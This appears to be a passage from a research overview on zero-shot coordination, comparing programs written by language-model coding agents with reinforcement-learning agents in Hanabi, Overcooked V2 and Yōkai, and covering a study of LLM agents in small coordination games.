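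The network in the hybrid has no explicit belief. It learns its conventions from a program that may have one, and the rest of the inference happens in its hidden state. The comparison also favors the hybrids, because they learned from programs written by people who had read the conventions that the bot follows, while the networks trained by reinforcement learning alone had no such source. The hybrids therefore solve a different problem from zero-shot coordination, which rules out agreeing on conventions for a particular game.

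Written conventions also help in larger teams. With three players, ordinary IPPO agents average 24.59 in cross-play but 7.18 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Astra's programs with the conventions average 22.72 with the bot, and the hybrid 22.91. With five players, the programs score higher than the hybrid, averaging 20.91 with the bot compared with 20.03.

The programs even use the finesse, in which a player infers an unseen card from a hint to someone else. Opportunities for a finesse came up on about 0.4% of turns in three-player games. Astra's programs gave the right hint in 43% of these cases, and the other two players responded correctly in 32%. The hybrid trained from them completed the finesse in 45%, close to the bot's 48%. The IPPO agents never tried it, and programs written without the conventions almost never did.

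### Overcooked V2 and Yōkai

*OvercookedV2* made the cooking game harder for unfamiliar partners by requiring them to infer what they cannot see. Each cook sees only nearby parts of the kitchen, the requested recipe changes at random, and in many kitchens only one cook can see the recipe. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a team that misreads its signals can end with a negative score.

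The six standard kitchens come in three kinds. In the grounded kitchens, a cook can give up five points to press a button that shows the recipe. In the demonstration kitchens, a cook can reveal the recipe by putting the right ingredient into the shared pot. The test-time kitchens have no such obvious signal, so the cooks have to agree on a code during the game and check it against the result of each delivery.

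The table gives self-play and cross-play scores for ordinary self-play training and for two of the coding agents. The middle column is the best cross-play score of any earlier method in the comparison.

| Kitchen | Self-play training | Best earlier cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
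| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

The coding agents win by a wide margin, but the comparison leaves out high-entropy IPPO and OBL. In the grounded kitchens, the coding agents score lower with copies of themselves than self-play agents do with theirs, probably in part because they use the button, which lowers their score, instead of inventing a code that doesn't.

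In the test-time kitchens, several programs use Bayesian updating to infer the partner's code. One Astra program keeps a probability for each way the cook might interpret its arrangements of markers. When the cook starts a dish, the program multiplies each interpretation's probability by 0.98 if that interpretation implied the dish, by 0.02 if it implied the other dish, and by 0.35 if it implied no response. Before each of these updates, the program averages its current probabilities with the original prior, giving them weights of 85% and 15%.

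That last step keeps the program from becoming too certain. Suppose there are only two interpretations, equally likely at first, and the cook has followed one for so long that the program is more than 99% sure of it. If the cook then makes one dish that fits only the other interpretation, the probability of that other interpretation rises to about 0.80. In the example of the prompter who becomes a saver, exact updating without forgetting needed fourteen contrary observations.

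Another Astra program for the same kitchen simply remembers which dish followed each signal and reuses the signals that worked. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for the wide kitchen that weighs 17 possible meanings of its partner's position and direction, including that they mean nothing. The researchers did not test any program with its posterior removed, so the scores show that learning the partner's code is useful but not that doing so requires explicit probabilities.

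In two-player Yōkai with nine cards, Astra's and Fable's programs averaged 7.3 and 7.0 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. When players had to remember the cards themselves, the programs averaged 6.5 and 6.9, above the human average of 5.7, while the earlier methods scored almost nothing. With 16 cards, both models' programs averaged 8.0, while ordinary IPPO scored zero.

One of Astra's programs for the 16-card game separates tentative beliefs from certain ones. If the partner has looked at two cards and moves one next to the other, the program takes this as tentative evidence that their colours match and uses it when choosing where to move cards. It ignores that evidence when deciding whether to end the game, and stops only if it is certain of every colour. A wrong guess about the partner's intentions can therefore waste a move but cannot lose the game by itself.

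### Whether the models already knew the answers

Unlike a network that starts from random weights, a language model may have been trained on text about these games. The researchers tested for this by asking the models about Overcooked V2 and the H-Group's conventions.

GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens or explain what made them difficult, yet its programs beat every earlier method. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, but no model reproduced a layout exactly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, where Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for agents trained in self-play.

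These tests make it unlikely that the models copied finished solutions for Overcooked V2. The evidence is weaker for Hanabi, where the models correctly answered 83% to 89% of questions about the conventions but only 42% to 75% of worked examples. Their knowledge of the conventions probably explains why programs written without the conventions scored 7 to 15 points with the Will-Hanabi bot, while the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored about 4 to 6.

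Shared training data could also help less directly. Two models trained on much the same text may favor the same strategy even if neither has seen the game. This does not disqualify the result, since people also start with common ideas about what actions mean, but these programs do not have to derive all of their shared assumptions from the rules.

### Small games that still cause trouble

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find common ground in nine small games, each designed to isolate one difficulty. A text agent calls the model for every move, while a code agent calls it once to write a complete program, with no chance to test and revise it.

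One task is the game with the pet, in which Alice does best with a stranger if she pays to remove the barrier. Most text agents built on leading models signalled with the light instead. Gemini 3 Pro consistently took "on" to mean a cat, which worked when it played with a copy of itself, but GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean a dog, and each treated its own code as obvious.

GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy of itself. It removed the barrier about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the original game correctly. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of the nine games.

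The coding agents in the Hanabi comparison did far better, partly because they used newer models and could revise their work. Feedback from test games improved cross-play over the first attempt in all 30 combinations of three models and ten tasks. But newer models don't reliably help in the game with the pet, where GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier much less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles and give it to all their agents. Their version rules out any action that relies on an arbitrary code or division of roles. Text agents given these principles consistently removed the barrier. The principles also lowered the failure rate of Grok 4.1 Fast in six of the nine games and of GPT-5.2 in five, but they rarely helped code agents.

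They then used an automatic search to generate such a text. The resulting text advises agents to prefer actions that are "reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". This resembles averaging over partner types, but it is expressed in words and uses no probabilities. Grok 4.1 Fast played better with this text than with the hand-written one.

The hand-written text makes agents too cautious in games that are long enough for them to learn a partner's code. They keep choosing the safe option and never form a convention. Hayler and colleagues expect agents trained with OBL to do the same.
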